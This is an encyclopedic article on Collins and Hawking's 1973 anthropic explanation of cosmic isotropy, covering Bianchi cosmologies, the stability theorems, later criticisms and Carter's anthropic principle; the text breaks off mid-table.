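# Collins and Hawking's anthropic explanation of why the universe is isotropic

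## What did Collins and Hawking want to explain, and what ideas did they start from?

The Collins–Hawking argument is a proposed explanation of why the universe looks almost the same in every direction. In *Why is the universe isotropic?* (1973), C. B. Collins and Stephen Hawking, both then at Cambridge, studied a large family of model universes and found that hardly any become uniform in all directions as they expand. They suggested that our universe is one of the exceptions because only those contain galaxies, and therefore observers. The paper was one of the first published in cosmology to appeal to the conditions observers need to exist, and its answer to the title question, "because we are here", drew attention well outside the field.

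### Isotropy, homogeneity and the Friedmann models

A universe is isotropic if it looks the same in every direction, and homogeneous if it has the same properties at every place at a given cosmic time. Stars and galaxies make the universe uneven on small scales, so cosmologists apply both words to averages over very large regions. A universe with galaxies arranged in concentric shells would look isotropic from the centre but would not be homogeneous. One that expands faster along one axis than along the others can be homogeneous without being isotropic. But a universe that is isotropic around every point must also be homogeneous.

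The Friedmann models, named after the Russian mathematician Alexander Friedmann, are expanding universes with both properties exactly. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, reduces in their case to one main equation:

H² = 8πGρ/3 − kc²/a²

Here a is the scale factor, which grows in proportion to the distances between galaxies, H is the rate of expansion, ρ is the density of matter and radiation, G is the constant of gravitation and c is the speed of light. The number k describes the curvature of space: +1 for closed, 0 for flat and −1 for open. If the cosmological constant (an extra term that Einstein's equations permit) is zero, a closed universe filled with ordinary matter eventually recollapses, while flat and open ones expand for ever. The flat model expands at the critical rate, the lowest at which a universe of its density avoids recollapse, so ρ = 3H²/8πG. An open universe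 expands faster than the critical rate for its density.

Collins and Hawking assumed that the universe is homogeneous, but not that it is isotropic. Cosmologists sort such universes by their symmetries into classes called Bianchi types. In the simplest, type I, space is flat and can expand at different rates H₁, H₂ and H₃ along three perpendicular axes. The shear σ measures how far these rates differ from their mean H, and is defined by σ² = ½[(H₁−H)² + (H₂−H)² + (H₃−H)²]. The ratio σ/H measures the unevenness of the expansion relative to its mean rate, and is zero in a Friedmann model.

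### From assumption to puzzle

For decades cosmologists assumed that the universe was isotropic, which made Einstein's equations solvable. As Barrow (2015) recalls in *Some Generalities About Generality*, they thought it was small irregularities such as galaxies that needed explaining. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson discovered the microwave background, a faint radiation left over from the hot early universe. By 1967 measurements had shown that its temperature is very nearly equal all over the sky, and cosmologists now needed to explain why the universe is so smooth.

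In *The Anisotropy of the Universe at Large Times*, a short 1973 talk on his work with Collins, Hawking explained what can be learned about the whole universe from the microwave background radiation. Observers on Earth have no reason to think they occupy a special position, so they should expect the radiation to look equally even from everywhere else. Jürgen Ehlers, P. Geren and Rainer Sachs had proved in 1968 that the radiation can be exactly isotropic at every point only in a Friedmann model. Since the observed radiation was known to be isotropic to about 0.1 per cent, the universe had to be close to such a model on the largest scales.

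It was harder to settle how close the expansion was to isotropic, because the same unevenness in the radiation can go with different amounts of shear in different Bianchi types. The answer also depends on when the radiation last scattered off matter. For closed universes, Hawking gave an upper limit on the shear of one part in 1,000 and a limit on rotation of at most 3 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds of arc per century, which he thought remarkably small. In open universes, the axes of shear can spiral through space, and with the tightest spiral Hawking allowed, the expansion rate might still have varied with direction by one part in eight. The isotropy that Collins and Hawking set out to explain was therefore well established for the radiation but, in some models, only loosely for the expansion.

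Satellite data have since made the limits much tighter. Coley and Lim (2006), in *Cosmic microwave background limits on spatially homogeneous cosmological models*, reviewed the limits that the COBE satellite's map of the radiation places on σ/(√3H) today. In type I models it cannot exceed about 2 × 10⁻⁹, but a limit that assumes far less about the model is weaker, at 10⁻⁴. Saadeh and colleagues (2016), in *How isotropic is the Universe?*, used data from the later Planck satellite to simultaneously test all the ways a Bianchi universe can depart from isotropy, and found odds of 121,000 to 1 against anisotropic expansion. Some shear could still have arisen late in cosmic history. Palacios-Córdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Anisotropic Universes in Light of Background Cosmological Observations*, fitted models of this sort to recent data and argued that present-day shear need not be negligible,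 although the statistics favoured the standard isotropic model in most cases.

A separate dispute concerns the dipole, an excess on one side of the sky that the Earth's motion should produce both in the radiation and in counts of distant quasars and radio sources. The dipole in the counts is up to about twice as large as the radiation predicts. *Clustering properties of the CatWISE2020 quasar catalogue* (2025) treats its statistical significance as settled, and *The kinematic cosmic dipole beyond Ellis and Baldwin* (2026) finds that it survives a looser assumption about the quasars' spectra. But *The CatWISE2020 Quasar dipole* (2025) re-examines uncertainties that earlier analyses may have underestimated. A dipole in source counts is a different quantity from shear, so even a confirmed discrepancy would not by itself mean that space expands unevenly.

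### Chaotic cosmology

According to Bettini's history, *Anthropic Reasoning in Cosmology*, cosmologists in the late 1960s took two approaches to the new puzzle. Some looked for a process that would have smoothed out an irregular beginning, while others accepted the observed state and asked how special the beginning must have been to produce it.

The American relativist Charles Misner led the search for a smoothing process, called "chaotic cosmology". He hoped to show that almost any initial state would turn into an isotropically expanding universe after some ten billion years, so nobody would need to assume a special beginning. But, as Barrow notes, if nearly every beginning leads to the same result, we can learn nothing from today's isotropy about which beginning occurred.

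Misner proposed a kind of friction as the mechanism. In the very early universe, neutrinos travelled far between collisions. Those moving along a fast-expanding axis lost more energy than those moving along a slow one, so their pressure became uneven and worked against the unequal expansion. Collisions then turned the energy of the anisotropy into heat. Yakov Zel'dovich in Moscow suggested that particle creation would have a similar effect. *Isotropization of homogeneous cosmological models*, a paper from the same conference as Hawking's talk, reports that several worked examples did tend towards isotropy on their own, but the general case proved more complicated.

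The heat later became the main objection. Barrow and Matzner (1977), in *The homogeneity and isotropy of the Universe*, argued that only a limited amount of smoothing can have happened, because the heat it produced would still be here. At redshift z, when distances were smaller by a factor of 1 + z, the energy density of anisotropy was higher than it would be today by a factor of roughly (1 + z)⁶, and that of radiation by only (1 + z)⁴. So the earlier anisotropy turned into radiation, the more radiation would be left over. Today's universe contains about 10⁸ photons for every baryon (a proton or neutron), which limits how much radiation the smoothing can have produced. If the smoothing took place at the Planck time, about 10⁻⁴³ seconds after the start, the anisotropy must have been so slight that, without any smoothing, its energy at redshift 10¹⁰ would have been less than 10⁻³⁹ of that in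 ordinary matter. Such a universe would have been practically isotropic from the start. Barrow and Matzner allowed for a moderate amount of friction, which might even account for the photons, but they ruled out smoothing from arbitrary chaos.

Collins and Hawking wrote before this objection was raised, and they had a different reason for doubting that friction was enough. Hawking said that such processes might reduce the anisotropy but could not remove it completely, so the universe would stay isotropic only if the small departures that remained did not grow afterwards. They therefore asked whether an arbitrary anisotropy dies away as a homogeneous universe expands, and found that in general it does not. They considered the smoothing programme a failure and turned to an idea from outside the study of anisotropy.

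### Dicke's reply to Dirac

That line of thought began in 1937, when the physicist Paul Dirac noticed that two very large numbers were roughly equal. The electric force between a proton and an electron is about 10³⁹ times the gravitational force between them, and the age of the universe is also about 10³⁹ times the time light takes to cross an electron. Dirac thought this could not be chance. But the age grows while the ratio of forces should stay fixed, so the two numbers would match at only one epoch. To keep them equal at all times, Dirac proposed that the strength of gravity is inversely proportional to the age of the universe.

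Robert Dicke, a physicist at Princeton, saw a gap in the argument. Dirac had assumed that the present is a random moment, and Dicke replied, first in papers of 1957 and most famously in a letter to *Nature* in 1961, that it cannot be. Kragh (2010), in *The Road to the Anthropic Principle*, reconstructs the reasoning. Physicists contain carbon, which stars have to make and scatter before planets and living things can form, so nobody could have measured the age of the universe much earlier than this. Much later, the stars that keep planets warm will have burned out. The time of measurement must therefore be of the same order as the lifetime of a star, and the theory of stars gives that lifetime as roughly

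T ≈ (ħ/Mc²) × (ħc/GM²)

where M is the mass of the proton and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The second bracket is the large number that expresses the weakness of gravity. Anyone who measures the age of the universe in units of the first bracket will thus get a number near the second, to within the few powers of ten that the coincidence involves, with no change in gravity at all.

Dicke had identified a selection effect, a bias in what we observe that comes from the conditions needed for anyone to observe at all. Dirac conceded that there was no decisive argument either way. But on Dicke's view habitable planets could exist only for a limited period, and Dirac wrote, "I prefer the one that allows the possibility of endless life."

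### Carter's categories and the world ensemble

Brandon Carter, an Australian-born theorist at Cambridge, widened Dicke's idea from the time at which observers live to the kind of universe in which they can live. Carter presented the extension at a meeting in Princeton on 21 February 1970, with Hawking, Dicke and Misner among those present. The talk remained unpublished, but Bettini quotes from the typescript, which sorts the coincidences of physics and cosmology into three categories:

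- Category I holds those that ordinary physics explains outright. The masses of stars, for instance, all lie near a value fixed by the strength of gravity and the mass of the proton.
- Category II holds those whose explanation must also take into account the position of the observers, as in Dicke's argument about the age of the universe.
- Category III holds those that depend on the constants or initial conditions of the universe itself, but that a physicist could have predicted because observers could not exist otherwise.

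Carter's example of the last category was the relation Gρ/H² ≈ 1 between the present density and expansion rate. Apart from a numerical factor, this is the condition for the flat Friedmann model, so Carter was already claiming that observers can exist only in a universe that expands at nearly the critical rate. Collins and Hawking adopted this claim and argued that isotropy also follows from it.

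Carter doubted that a category III prediction counts as an explanation, because showing that observers need a certain feature does not show why the feature is there. For anyone who wanted more, he offered the world ensemble, a hypothetical collection of universes with all possible combinations of initial conditions and fundamental constants. Observers can exist only in some of these universes, which Carter called the cognizable subset. If every universe in that subset has a certain feature, every observer in the ensemble will see it, and there is nothing left to explain. Ordinarily, one would need a probability measure, a rule for how common each kind of universe is, and Carter admitted that choosing one was a deep problem. The problem is largely avoided if the whole subset shares the feature. Collins and Hawking adopted a more modest ensemble of infinitely many universes with all possible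 initial conditions. Their argument does not need the fundamental constants to vary.

### The paper and the Cracow symposium

The *Astrophysical Journal* received the first draft of the paper on 29 June 1972 and a revised version on 25 September, and published it in 1973. George Ellis (2011) writes in an *Editorial note* to a reprint of Carter's later paper that Collins, Hawking and Carter worked at the same institution and discussed these questions with one another. Because Carter had not yet published anything on the subject, many readers first met the ideas in the 1973 paper, where Collins and Hawking applied them to isotropy and credited them to Dicke and Carter.

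Carter gave his own account at a symposium of the International Astronomical Union, held in Cracow from 10 to 12 September 1973 to mark 500 years since the birth of Copernicus. Hawking presented the isotropy result in a session on the structure of singularities, chaired by John Wheeler of Princeton. Carter spoke afterwards at Wheeler's request, apparently in place of a speaker who did not appear. Hawking began from the Copernican idea that humans occupy no special position and ended by calling isotropy, "in a sense", a consequence of human existence. In the printed version of his talk, *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology* (1974), Carter warned against taking the Copernican idea too far and named the alternative the anthropic principle.

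Carter stated a weak and a strong version of the anthropic principle. According to the weak principle, observers must take into account that their location is privileged, at least to the extent of being "compatible with our existence as observers". Location includes time, so Dicke's argument is an example of the weak principle. According to the strong principle, the universe itself, including its fundamental parameters, "must be such as to admit the creation of observers" at some stage. The word "must" has caused much trouble because it can suggest that the universe exists for the sake of observers. Ellis reads it as a deduction that, since observers exist, the universe must have the properties they require.

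Carter held that a prediction from the weak principle can be a complete physical explanation, but that one from the strong principle cannot fully satisfy a physicist, because a deeper theory might still account for the same fact. He allowed that the world ensemble could turn a strong prediction into an explanation, though only "as a last resort". The Collins–Hawking argument falls under the strong principle, since a universe's expansion rate and remaining shear are properties of the whole universe and not of anyone's place in it. It therefore depends on the ensemble in a way that Dicke's argument did not.

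Collins and Hawking argued that, among all homogeneous universes, those that approach isotropy over time have measure zero, meaning that they take up no volume in the space of possibilities, just as a line takes up no area in a plane. They also argued that galaxies, and therefore observers, can form only in universes that expand at very nearly the critical rate, and that such universes generally do approach isotropy. If universes with every possible beginning exist, observers will therefore find themselves in an isotropic one.

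## Do most universes fail to become isotropic?

The measure-zero claim is a mathematical statement about homogeneous universes. Whether it is relevant to the isotropy we observe depends on why anisotropy decays in some of these universes and persists in others, and on what Collins and Hawking meant by "approaching isotropy".

### The Bianchi types

In a homogeneous universe, combinations of three independent motions that leave the geometry unchanged can carry any point to any other. The Bianchi types differ in how these motions combine. In type I they are shifts along three straight axes, and their order doesn't matter. In type VII a shift along one axis also turns the other two, so the directions of fastest and slowest expansion spiral through space. Type VII_0 corresponds to flat space and type VII_h to negatively curved space, where the number h sets how tightly the spiral winds relative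 to the curvature. MacCallum notes in *Inhomogeneous and anisotropic cosmologies* that Einstein's equations for such universes reduce to ordinary differential equations in time.

Five types contain Friedmann models as special cases. Barrow and Kodama, in *The Isotropy of Compact Universes*, give the number of constants one must fix to single out one universe filled with a perfect fluid (a fluid without viscosity or heat flow):

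| Friedmann model | Types that contain it | Constants for the most general of these types | Constants for the Friedmann model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | I, VII_0 | 7 (VII_0) | 0 |
| Open | V, VII_h | 8 (VII_h) | 1 |
| Closed | IX | 8 (IX) | 1 |

Type I needs only two constants, so it is a much narrower class than VII_0. The flat Friedmann universe is a single point in the seven-dimensional space of VII_0 universes, and the open Friedmann universes form a line in an eight-dimensional space. Exactly isotropic universes therefore have measure zero. Collins and Hawking still had to determine whether the other universes at least move towards isotropy.

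### Why shear dies away in type I

Let a be the average scale factor of a type I universe, so that volumes grow as a³. If the matter presses equally in all directions, Einstein's equations give, for each of the three axes,

d(Hᵢ − H)/dt = −3H(Hᵢ − H)

Each difference in expansion rate then shrinks as a⁻³, and so does the shear σ. The shear also adds a term to the Friedmann equation:

H² = 8πGρ/3 + σ²/3

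The new term falls as a⁻⁶, faster than the density of radiation (a⁻⁴) or of pressureless matter (a⁻³). Early on it can exceed both, in which case σ/H stays at √3 and one axis contracts. Once radiation dominates, H falls as a⁻², so σ/H falls as a⁻¹. Once pressureless matter dominates, H and σ/H both fall as a^(−3/2).

If distances grow a thousandfold, σ/H therefore drops by a factor of 1,000 when radiation dominates and about 30,000 when pressureless matter dominates. A type I universe with σ/H = 0.1 at redshift 1,000, when the microwave background last scattered, would have σ/H of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ today.

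### Why it persists in type VII_h

In the more general types, space can be more strongly curved in some directions than in others, and this drives the shear. The equation becomes

dσᵢⱼ/dt = −3Hσᵢⱼ − Sᵢⱼ

where σᵢⱼ describes the shear direction by direction and Sᵢⱼ describes the unevenness of the spatial curvature. In types I and V, Sᵢⱼ is zero. An open universe eventually becomes so thin that matter no longer affects its expansion, and the curvature term in the Friedmann equation then makes H fall as a⁻¹. In type V the shear still falls as a⁻³, so σ/H falls as a⁻² and the universe becomes isotropic.

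In type VII_h, Sᵢⱼ generally persists, and in this late stage it falls only as a⁻², the same rate as H². Expansion weakens the shear while uneven curvature renews it. The two effects can balance if σ falls in proportion to H, and σ/H then settles at a nonzero constant. In his talk at the 1973 symposium, *Isotropization of homogeneous cosmological models*, the Moscow cosmologist Igor Novikov remarked that type VII universes can be treated as circularly polarised gravitational waves in an evenly curved space. The final state of a VII_h universe is such a wave with almost no matter in it, an exact solution that Vladimir Lukash published in 1974.

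### What Collins and Hawking proved

Section 6.11 of the book by Barrow and Tipler (1986), *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*, lists the four conditions under which Collins and Hawking said that a universe approaches isotropy:

- It expands for ever.
- Its density is positive, and any streaming of matter relative to the homogeneous space dies away.
- The ratio σ/H tends to zero.
- The accumulated distortion, the integral of σ over time, tends to a constant.

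The last condition matters because the temperature of the microwave background in each direction depends on the total stretching since the radiation last scattered.

Collins and Hawking also assumed that the tension in matter does not exceed its energy density, and that the sum of the pressures along the three axes is not negative. For ordinary fluids of positive density, the second assumption guarantees the strong energy condition, that ρ + 3p is not negative. It also rules out a positive cosmological constant, which acts like a negative pressure. A negative constant would make the universe recollapse, which would violate the first condition.

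In *Possible physical universes*, McCabe reconstructs how Collins and Hawking narrowed down the types of universe to consider. The rules for combining three motions form a six-dimensional space. Types VI_h, VII_h, VIII and IX occupy six-dimensional regions of it, while VII_0 has only five dimensions, V has three, and I is a single point. Collins and Hawking set aside every type with fewer than six dimensions as having measure zero. They also dropped VI_h and VIII, which contain no Friedmann model and so cannot become completely isotropic, leaving only VII_h and IX.

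For type VII_h, Collins and Hawking examined small departures from the open Friedmann model. One kind of departure only oscillated to first order, so they went to the next order and found that it grows, though only as the logarithm of time. This fits the balance described above, because H falls as 1/t in the late stage, so σ does too, and the integral of σ grows as ln t. The third and fourth conditions therefore both fail. Type IX universes that recollapse fail the first condition, although according to Hawking their anisotropy decreases until they reach their greatest size.

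These results established the measure-zero claim. Collins and Hawking also proved that if matter is pressureless, every VII_0 universe that starts close enough to the flat Friedmann model becomes isotropic. This does not contradict that claim, because VII_0 universes have measure zero, and it gave them the exceptional class that their explanation needed.

Both theorems describe what happens as time goes to infinity, but Collins and Hawking concluded in their abstract that only a small set of initial conditions seems to lead to a universe as isotropic as ours is now. Most later criticism concerns this inference from the infinite-time limit to the present.

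### Stable, but not asymptotically stable

A nudged planet can stay near its old orbit without ever returning to it exactly. The orbit is then stable but not asymptotically stable. A marble resting at the bottom of a bowl is asymptotically stable, because friction eventually brings it back to rest there after a nudge. Collins and Hawking required isotropy to be asymptotically stable, and they called it unstable when it was not.

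Barrow showed in 1982, and in more detail with Sonoda in 1986, that departures from isotropy in open universes stay bounded, with σ/H tending to a constant as time goes to infinity. Barrow and Tipler attribute the same result to work by Barrow and Stephen Siklos. Lukash's solution has two adjustable constants, which can be chosen to make the expansion as nearly isotropic as one likes. In the authors' view, this "considerably weakens" the Collins–Hawking conclusion.

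Siklos (1988), in *Asymptotic stability of spatially homogeneous spacetimes*, objected to Barrow and Sonoda's method. Their method used equations for the three main expansion rates and the conservation of matter, which are not always equivalent to Einstein's equations, so it cannot reliably determine whether a universe is stable. But the result that σ/H approaches a constant does not depend on this method. Novikov had already reported in 1973 that anisotropy "freezes" when curvature becomes dominant, and added that Collins and Hawking had found this independently. The two sides therefore agreed about how σ/H behaves but disagreed about whether to call it instability.

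The theorem does not imply that a nearly isotropic universe would become very anisotropic as measured by σ/H, although readers took "unstable" to mean this. Barrow's result does not rescue chaotic cosmology, however, because a large anisotropy need not go away. MacCallum reports that homogeneous universes typically end up with a shear of around 25 per cent of their expansion rate.

McCabe finds a related gap in the measure-zero claim. Our universe is only almost isotropic, and Collins and Hawking never showed that almost isotropic universes have measure zero. Even a narrow strip around a line has area, though the line itself has none. Likewise, if small shear stays small, the universes with σ/H below, say, 0.001 should fill some volume. The theorem doesn't determine whether that volume is a large or tiny share of the whole.

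### The far future and the young universe

The shear in a VII_h universe levels off only after curvature dominates matter, and our universe has spent little or no time in that stage. If matter supplies a tenth of the critical density today and curvature accounts for the rest of the expansion, the curvature term is nine times the matter term. This ratio grows in proportion to the scale factor, so the two terms were equal when distances were a ninth of their present size, at redshift 8. Distances have grown about a thousandfold since the microwave background last scattered, and matter would have dominated for all but the last ninefold growth. Barrow and Kodama therefore conclude that the theorem is mainly about the future. Even if it had shown that open universes become isotropic at late times, that would not explain why ours was isotropic so early.

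A universe can also be nearly isotropic for a long time but not permanently. *Relativistic cosmology and large-scale structure* (2007) describes Friedmann models as saddle points for many Bianchi universes, meaning that these universes approach a Friedmann model, stay close to it for a long time and then move away. *Relativistic gravity in the inhomogeneous Universe* (2024) gives type VII_h as an example. Barrow and Tipler point out that even types VI_h and VIII, which Collins and Hawking excluded, can in principle come arbitrarily close to isotropy.

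Collins and Hawking considered the possibility that the universe is open and still young, and will become anisotropic later, but they were "rather unhappy" with it. Barrow and Tipler defended it with an anthropic argument of their own. The universe is about 10¹⁰ years old. All stars will have burned out after about 10¹² years, galaxies will have collapsed into black holes after about 10¹⁸, and nuclear matter may have decayed after about 10³¹. Observers who live on planets should therefore expect to live early in cosmic history, before any late anisotropy becomes noticeable. This is a weak anthropic argument, like Dicke's. It explains why nobody sees the late anisotropy, but not why the universe was already so isotropic when the microwave background last scattered.

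### The flat case under radiation

The second theorem assumes pressureless matter, which has dominated for only a small part of the expansion. Barrow and Tipler date the radiation era from 10⁻⁴³ to about 10¹² seconds after the Big Bang, and the matter era from then until now, about 10¹⁷ seconds after it. Since distances grow as t^(1/2) under radiation and t^(2/3) under pressureless matter, they grew by a factor of more than 10²⁷ in the first era and only about 2,000 in the second. Barrow and Tipler argued that a flat universe could have become steadily more irregular during the radiation era, and that these irregularities might have decayed far too little since then to produce the isotropy we see.

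Novikov's work supports a milder version of this objection. He found that when radiation dominates, σ/H does fall in type VII universes, but only as 1/ln(t/t_F), where t_F is the time at which the expansion became nearly isotropic. Over the whole radiation era, σ/H falls by a factor of only about 100, whereas in type I it would fall by a factor of more than 10²⁷. The accumulated distortion therefore grows as ln(ln t), extremely slowly but without limit, so the fourth Collins–Hawking condition fails even though the third holds.

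Novikov used the same calculation to work back from the microwave background. Data at the time limited its temperature differences to about 3 parts in 1,000. For a universe near the critical density, t_F then had to be close to the Planck time, so the expansion must have been isotropic practically from the start. Novikov's formula gives differences of nearly one part in 1,000 even if t_F equals the Planck time. Satellites have since measured differences of only about one part in 100,000. Unless something like inflation intervened, a type VII_0 universe that began with a large anisotropy could not look like ours.

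Isotropy also involves more than even expansion. Weyl curvature is the part of spacetime curvature that carries tidal forces and gravitational waves, and it is zero in a Friedmann model. Barrow and Kodama report that in VII_0 universes it grows relative to the expansion rate while radiation dominates, then tends to a constant, not necessarily small, once pressureless matter dominates. *Tilted Bianchi VII_0 cosmologies* contrasts this behaviour with that of type I universes, which become isotropic whether they are filled with matter or radiation. Collins and Hawking did not require the Weyl curvature to vanish. Large Weyl curvature need not produce large temperature differences in the microwave background, so a universe could expand almost evenly and have an even sky while its geometry remained far from that of a Friedmann model.

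### Finite space and restricted beginnings

The theorems also assume that flat and open universes are infinite. Space can be finite without positive curvature if its opposite sides join up. For example, an object that leaves one face of a cube might re-enter through the opposite face. Barrow and Kodama proved that finite universes of types V and VII_h must be exactly isotropic. An anisotropic universe of either type contains a field of directions that spreads out at the same rate everywhere. In a finite space without edges, the total spreading must be zero, because whatever flows out of one region flows into another. So no such field can exist, and the anisotropy that Collins and Hawking found to persist is impossible. Finite flat spaces still allow anisotropy, and the problems with type VII_0 under radiation remain.

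How special isotropy appears also depends on which initial conditions are allowed. In *Why the universe is not anisotropic* (1995), Barrow proposed a physical restriction on anisotropy at the Planck time. As Barrow and Kodama explain it, the energy of anisotropy, carried by very long gravitational waves, should not greatly exceed the Planck density, at which quantum effects of gravity become important. Barrow calculated that homogeneous universes would then show temperature differences of only about one part in a million today, so they would have no isotropy problem. The restriction excludes many of the initial conditions that made the measure-zero theorem seem relevant to our universe, though it does not refute the theorem.

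### Universes that are not homogeneous

After Hawking's talk at the 1973 symposium, the Soviet physicist Leonid Grishchuk objected that homogeneous universes are a narrow class. He argued that each one amounts to a symmetric universe plus a few simple disturbances. Type IX, for example, is a closed Friedmann universe plus the longest gravitational wave that fits into it. Disturbances that vary from place to place could drastically change conclusions such as how long a universe takes to become isotropic.

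Hawking agreed that the class was narrow but defended it as easy to analyse. He argued that a single growing disturbance is enough to show that the Friedmann model is unstable, so there was no need to study the rest. This is a good reply for open universes, provided "unstable" means only "not asymptotically stable". But the explanation also needs nearly flat universes to be stable, which requires every kind of disturbance to die away. Hawking maintained that in the flat and open models the homogeneous disturbances already include all those due to gravitational waves. Barrow and Tipler were less sure, and thought that flat universes might be unstable to inhomogeneous gravitational waves. For open universes, they thought that unevenness from place to place could only make the instability worse.

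In a general universe, the eight constants become eight functions of position, so homogeneous universes themselves have measure zero among all solutions of Einstein's equations. McCabe adds that nobody has found a satisfactory measure on this infinite-dimensional space of solutions, so it is unclear what "most universes" means.

Barrow and Tipler also raised the possibility of a single infinite universe that is isotropic in some regions and highly irregular in others. In such a universe, the Collins–Hawking theorems would not explain why the part we can see is isotropic, unless that part resembled a type VII universe. They suggested that an anthropic explanation might still be possible if life can arise only where the universe looks isotropic.

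## Why would observers find themselves only in nearly isotropic universes?

The stability results leave isotropic universes as rare exceptions. To explain why anyone should live in one, Collins and Hawking needed a link between isotropy and the conditions for life. Hawking set it out in his 1973 talk, and it amounts to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Observers need galaxies, and enough time for life to evolve in them.
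2. Galaxies form only in a universe that expands at close to the critical rate.
3. A universe that expands at close to the critical rate tends towards isotropy.
4. Therefore, if universes with every possible beginning exist, observers will see an isotropic one.

In the 1973 argument, strongly anisotropic universes lack observers because they expand at the wrong rate. The argument does not imply that anisotropy itself prevents galaxies from forming. Hawking concluded that isotropy and human existence both result from near-critical expansion, so neither has to produce the other. Later versions often make a stronger claim. For example, *Observational Indistinguishability and the Beginning of the Universe* (2026) presents the argument as if the structures life requires could not exist without near-isotropy. Hawking came close to this claim in *A Brief History of Time* (1988), where he supposed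 that galaxies and stars form only in the smooth regions of a mostly chaotic universe.

The first premise, like Dicke's argument, rests on life's need for elements made in stars. Hawking acknowledged in the book that some unimagined form of intelligence might need neither starlight nor heavy elements. So the premise is a reasonable assumption about life rather than a result of physics.

### Too slow and too fast

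With no cosmological constant, an isotropic universe expands at the critical rate when

H² = 8πGρ/3

A universe that expands more slowly than the critical rate recollapses, and a tiny shortfall early on makes this happen soon. Hawking calculated that if the rate had been lower by one part in 10¹² when the temperature was 10¹⁰ K, about one second after the Big Bang, the universe would have begun to recollapse when it was 1/3000 of its present size and still at 10,000 K.

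The figure follows from the Friedmann equation. If H is low by one part in 10¹², H² is low by two parts in 10¹², and the curvature term accounts for the difference. While radiation dominates, the density falls as a⁻⁴ and the curvature term only as a⁻², so the ratio of curvature to density grows as a². It reaches 1, and the expansion stops, when distances have grown about 700,000-fold and the temperature has dropped to roughly 14,000 K. Such a universe would last less than 100,000 years. In *A Brief History of Time*, Hawking wrote that a much smaller reduction, one part in 10¹⁷ one second after the Big Bang, would have stopped the universe from ever reaching its present size.

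If the expansion is too fast, the universe lasts for ever but matter thins out before it can gather. Consider a round region whose density exceeds the average by a fraction δ and which at first expands along with its surroundings. It behaves like a small Friedmann universe of its own, and it will stop expanding and collapse only if

8πGρ(1 + δ)/3 > H²

If the universe expands at exactly the critical rate, any excess density is enough for a region to collapse. If H² is 1 per cent above its critical value, δ must be more than 1 per cent. A region below this threshold will not reach it later, because δ and the threshold both grow in proportion to a once matter dominates, and δ stops growing when curvature takes over.

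The lumpier the early universe was, therefore, the further its expansion rate could be from critical. If galaxies grew from density excesses of one part in 1,000 when the microwave background last scattered, H² could have been at most 0.1 per cent above its critical value at that time. Distances have since grown a thousandfold, so the curvature term could now equal the matter term, and the density could be as low as half the critical value. With excesses of one part in 100, the density could be as low as an eleventh of the critical value. The second premise thus requires the expansion rate to have been very close to critical in the early universe, but only roughly critical today.

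### Carter's limits on curvature

Collins and Hawking took this reasoning from Carter, who published the derivation in 1974. Carter described each universe by a number κ, the curvature of space divided by the square of the radiation temperature. Curvature and the square of the temperature both fall as a⁻², so κ stays constant as the universe expands. The derivation also uses the masses of the proton and electron, m_p and m_e, the electron's charge e, and η, roughly the number of baryons per photon. Carter used units in which G, c, ħ and Boltzmann's constant (which converts temperature into energy) all equal 1.

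A closed universe, with positive κ, must last at least as long as a typical star. Its lifetime is about ηm_p/κ^(3/2) and the star's is about 1/m_p³, so

κ ≲ (ηm_p⁴)^(2/3)

An open universe, with negative κ, must allow galaxies to form. Density excesses cannot grow until matter outweighs radiation and has cooled enough to escape the radiation's pressure, which happens well below the temperature e⁴m_e that corresponds to the binding energy of hydrogen. Curvature must still be small compared with density at that point, which requires

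−κ < (e⁴m_e)(ηm_p)

Together the two limits imply that the density today is of the same order as H², unless η is far larger than it is in our universe. This rough equality was the third numerical coincidence that Carter set out to explain.

Carter noted that how strict the second limit is depends on the size of the initial density excesses. This is a weak point in the argument, because a universe with larger excesses could expand faster and still produce galaxies. But if the excesses are too large, most of the bound systems they produce are large black holes, according to *The Observer Strikes Back* (2015). An infinite universe whose excesses are typically small may still contain a few exceptional lumps that collapse however fast the rest expands. Observers could then exist in a universe expanding far above the critical rate, though they would be rare, and dismissing them requires a probability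 measure over universes after all.

### The flatness reading

Because the explanation of isotropy depends on the critical rate, it also answers why the universe began expanding at so nearly that rate, which cosmologists now call the flatness problem. Departures from the critical rate grow with time, so a universe still close to it after ten billion years must have begun extremely close.

McMullin's *Anthropic Explanation in Cosmology* (2005) treats the anthropic explanation as the main result of the 1973 paper. On this reading, Collins and Hawking discovered that a universe as isotropic as ours must have started out almost perfectly flat, and they explained the flatness by selection among many worlds. McMullin says the selection favors universes that last a long time. That is only half of the argument, because an open universe lasts forever however fast it expands. Universes that expand too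 fast are excluded because observers need galaxies, which can't form in them.

The anthropic explanation also allows much more curvature than we observe. Measurements now limit the curvature term to less than about 1 per cent of H², but galaxies could have formed in a universe where it was as large as the matter term. Selection therefore explains why the density is not a thousand times lower, but not why space is as flat as it is.

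### The cosmological constant

After Hawking's talk, the Polish cosmologist Michał Heller asked whether the results would change if the cosmological constant were not zero. Hawking replied that a large negative constant would make the universe collapse much sooner, before anisotropy could die away or life develop. A large positive constant would let anisotropy die away, but galaxies would not form in the late stages of the expansion. Human beings could therefore exist only in universes where the constant is very small or zero.

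In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg calculated a bound for a positive cosmological constant, finding that galaxies could still form if its energy density were several hundred times the present density of matter. Astronomers have since measured a small positive constant with an energy density about twice that of matter, which fits both Weinberg's bound and Hawking's answer.

Isotropy is not sufficient for life. A universe with a large positive cosmological constant would look the same in every direction but contain no galaxies.

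### Galaxies in an anisotropic universe

Calculations for type I universes give little support to the idea that shear stops galaxies from forming. If it did, that would directly explain why observers see an isotropic universe, and the third premise would hardly matter. Perko, Matzner and Shepley showed in *Galaxy formation in anisotropic cosmologies* (1972) that anisotropy links density excesses to gravitational waves and can speed up the growth of the excesses. In a flat Friedmann universe of pressureless matter, excesses grow as t^(2/3). In the anisotropic case they can grow as fast as t^(8/3), although even this faster growth did not settle how galaxies formed.

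Dimastrogiovanni, Fischler and Paban (2008), in *Perturbation Growth in Anisotropic Cosmologies*, worked out when the growth is faster. While shear dominates, distances along each axis change as t^((1+s)/3). The three values of s add up to zero and their squares add up to 6, so at least one axis has s of −1 or less, and at least one has s of 1 or more. For density ripples along an axis, the growth depends on how their wavelength compares with the horizon scale, roughly c/H:

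| Wavelength | Growth of the excess | Faster than t^(2/3) if |
|---|---|---|
| Much longer than c/H | t^(2(2−s)/3) | s < 1 |
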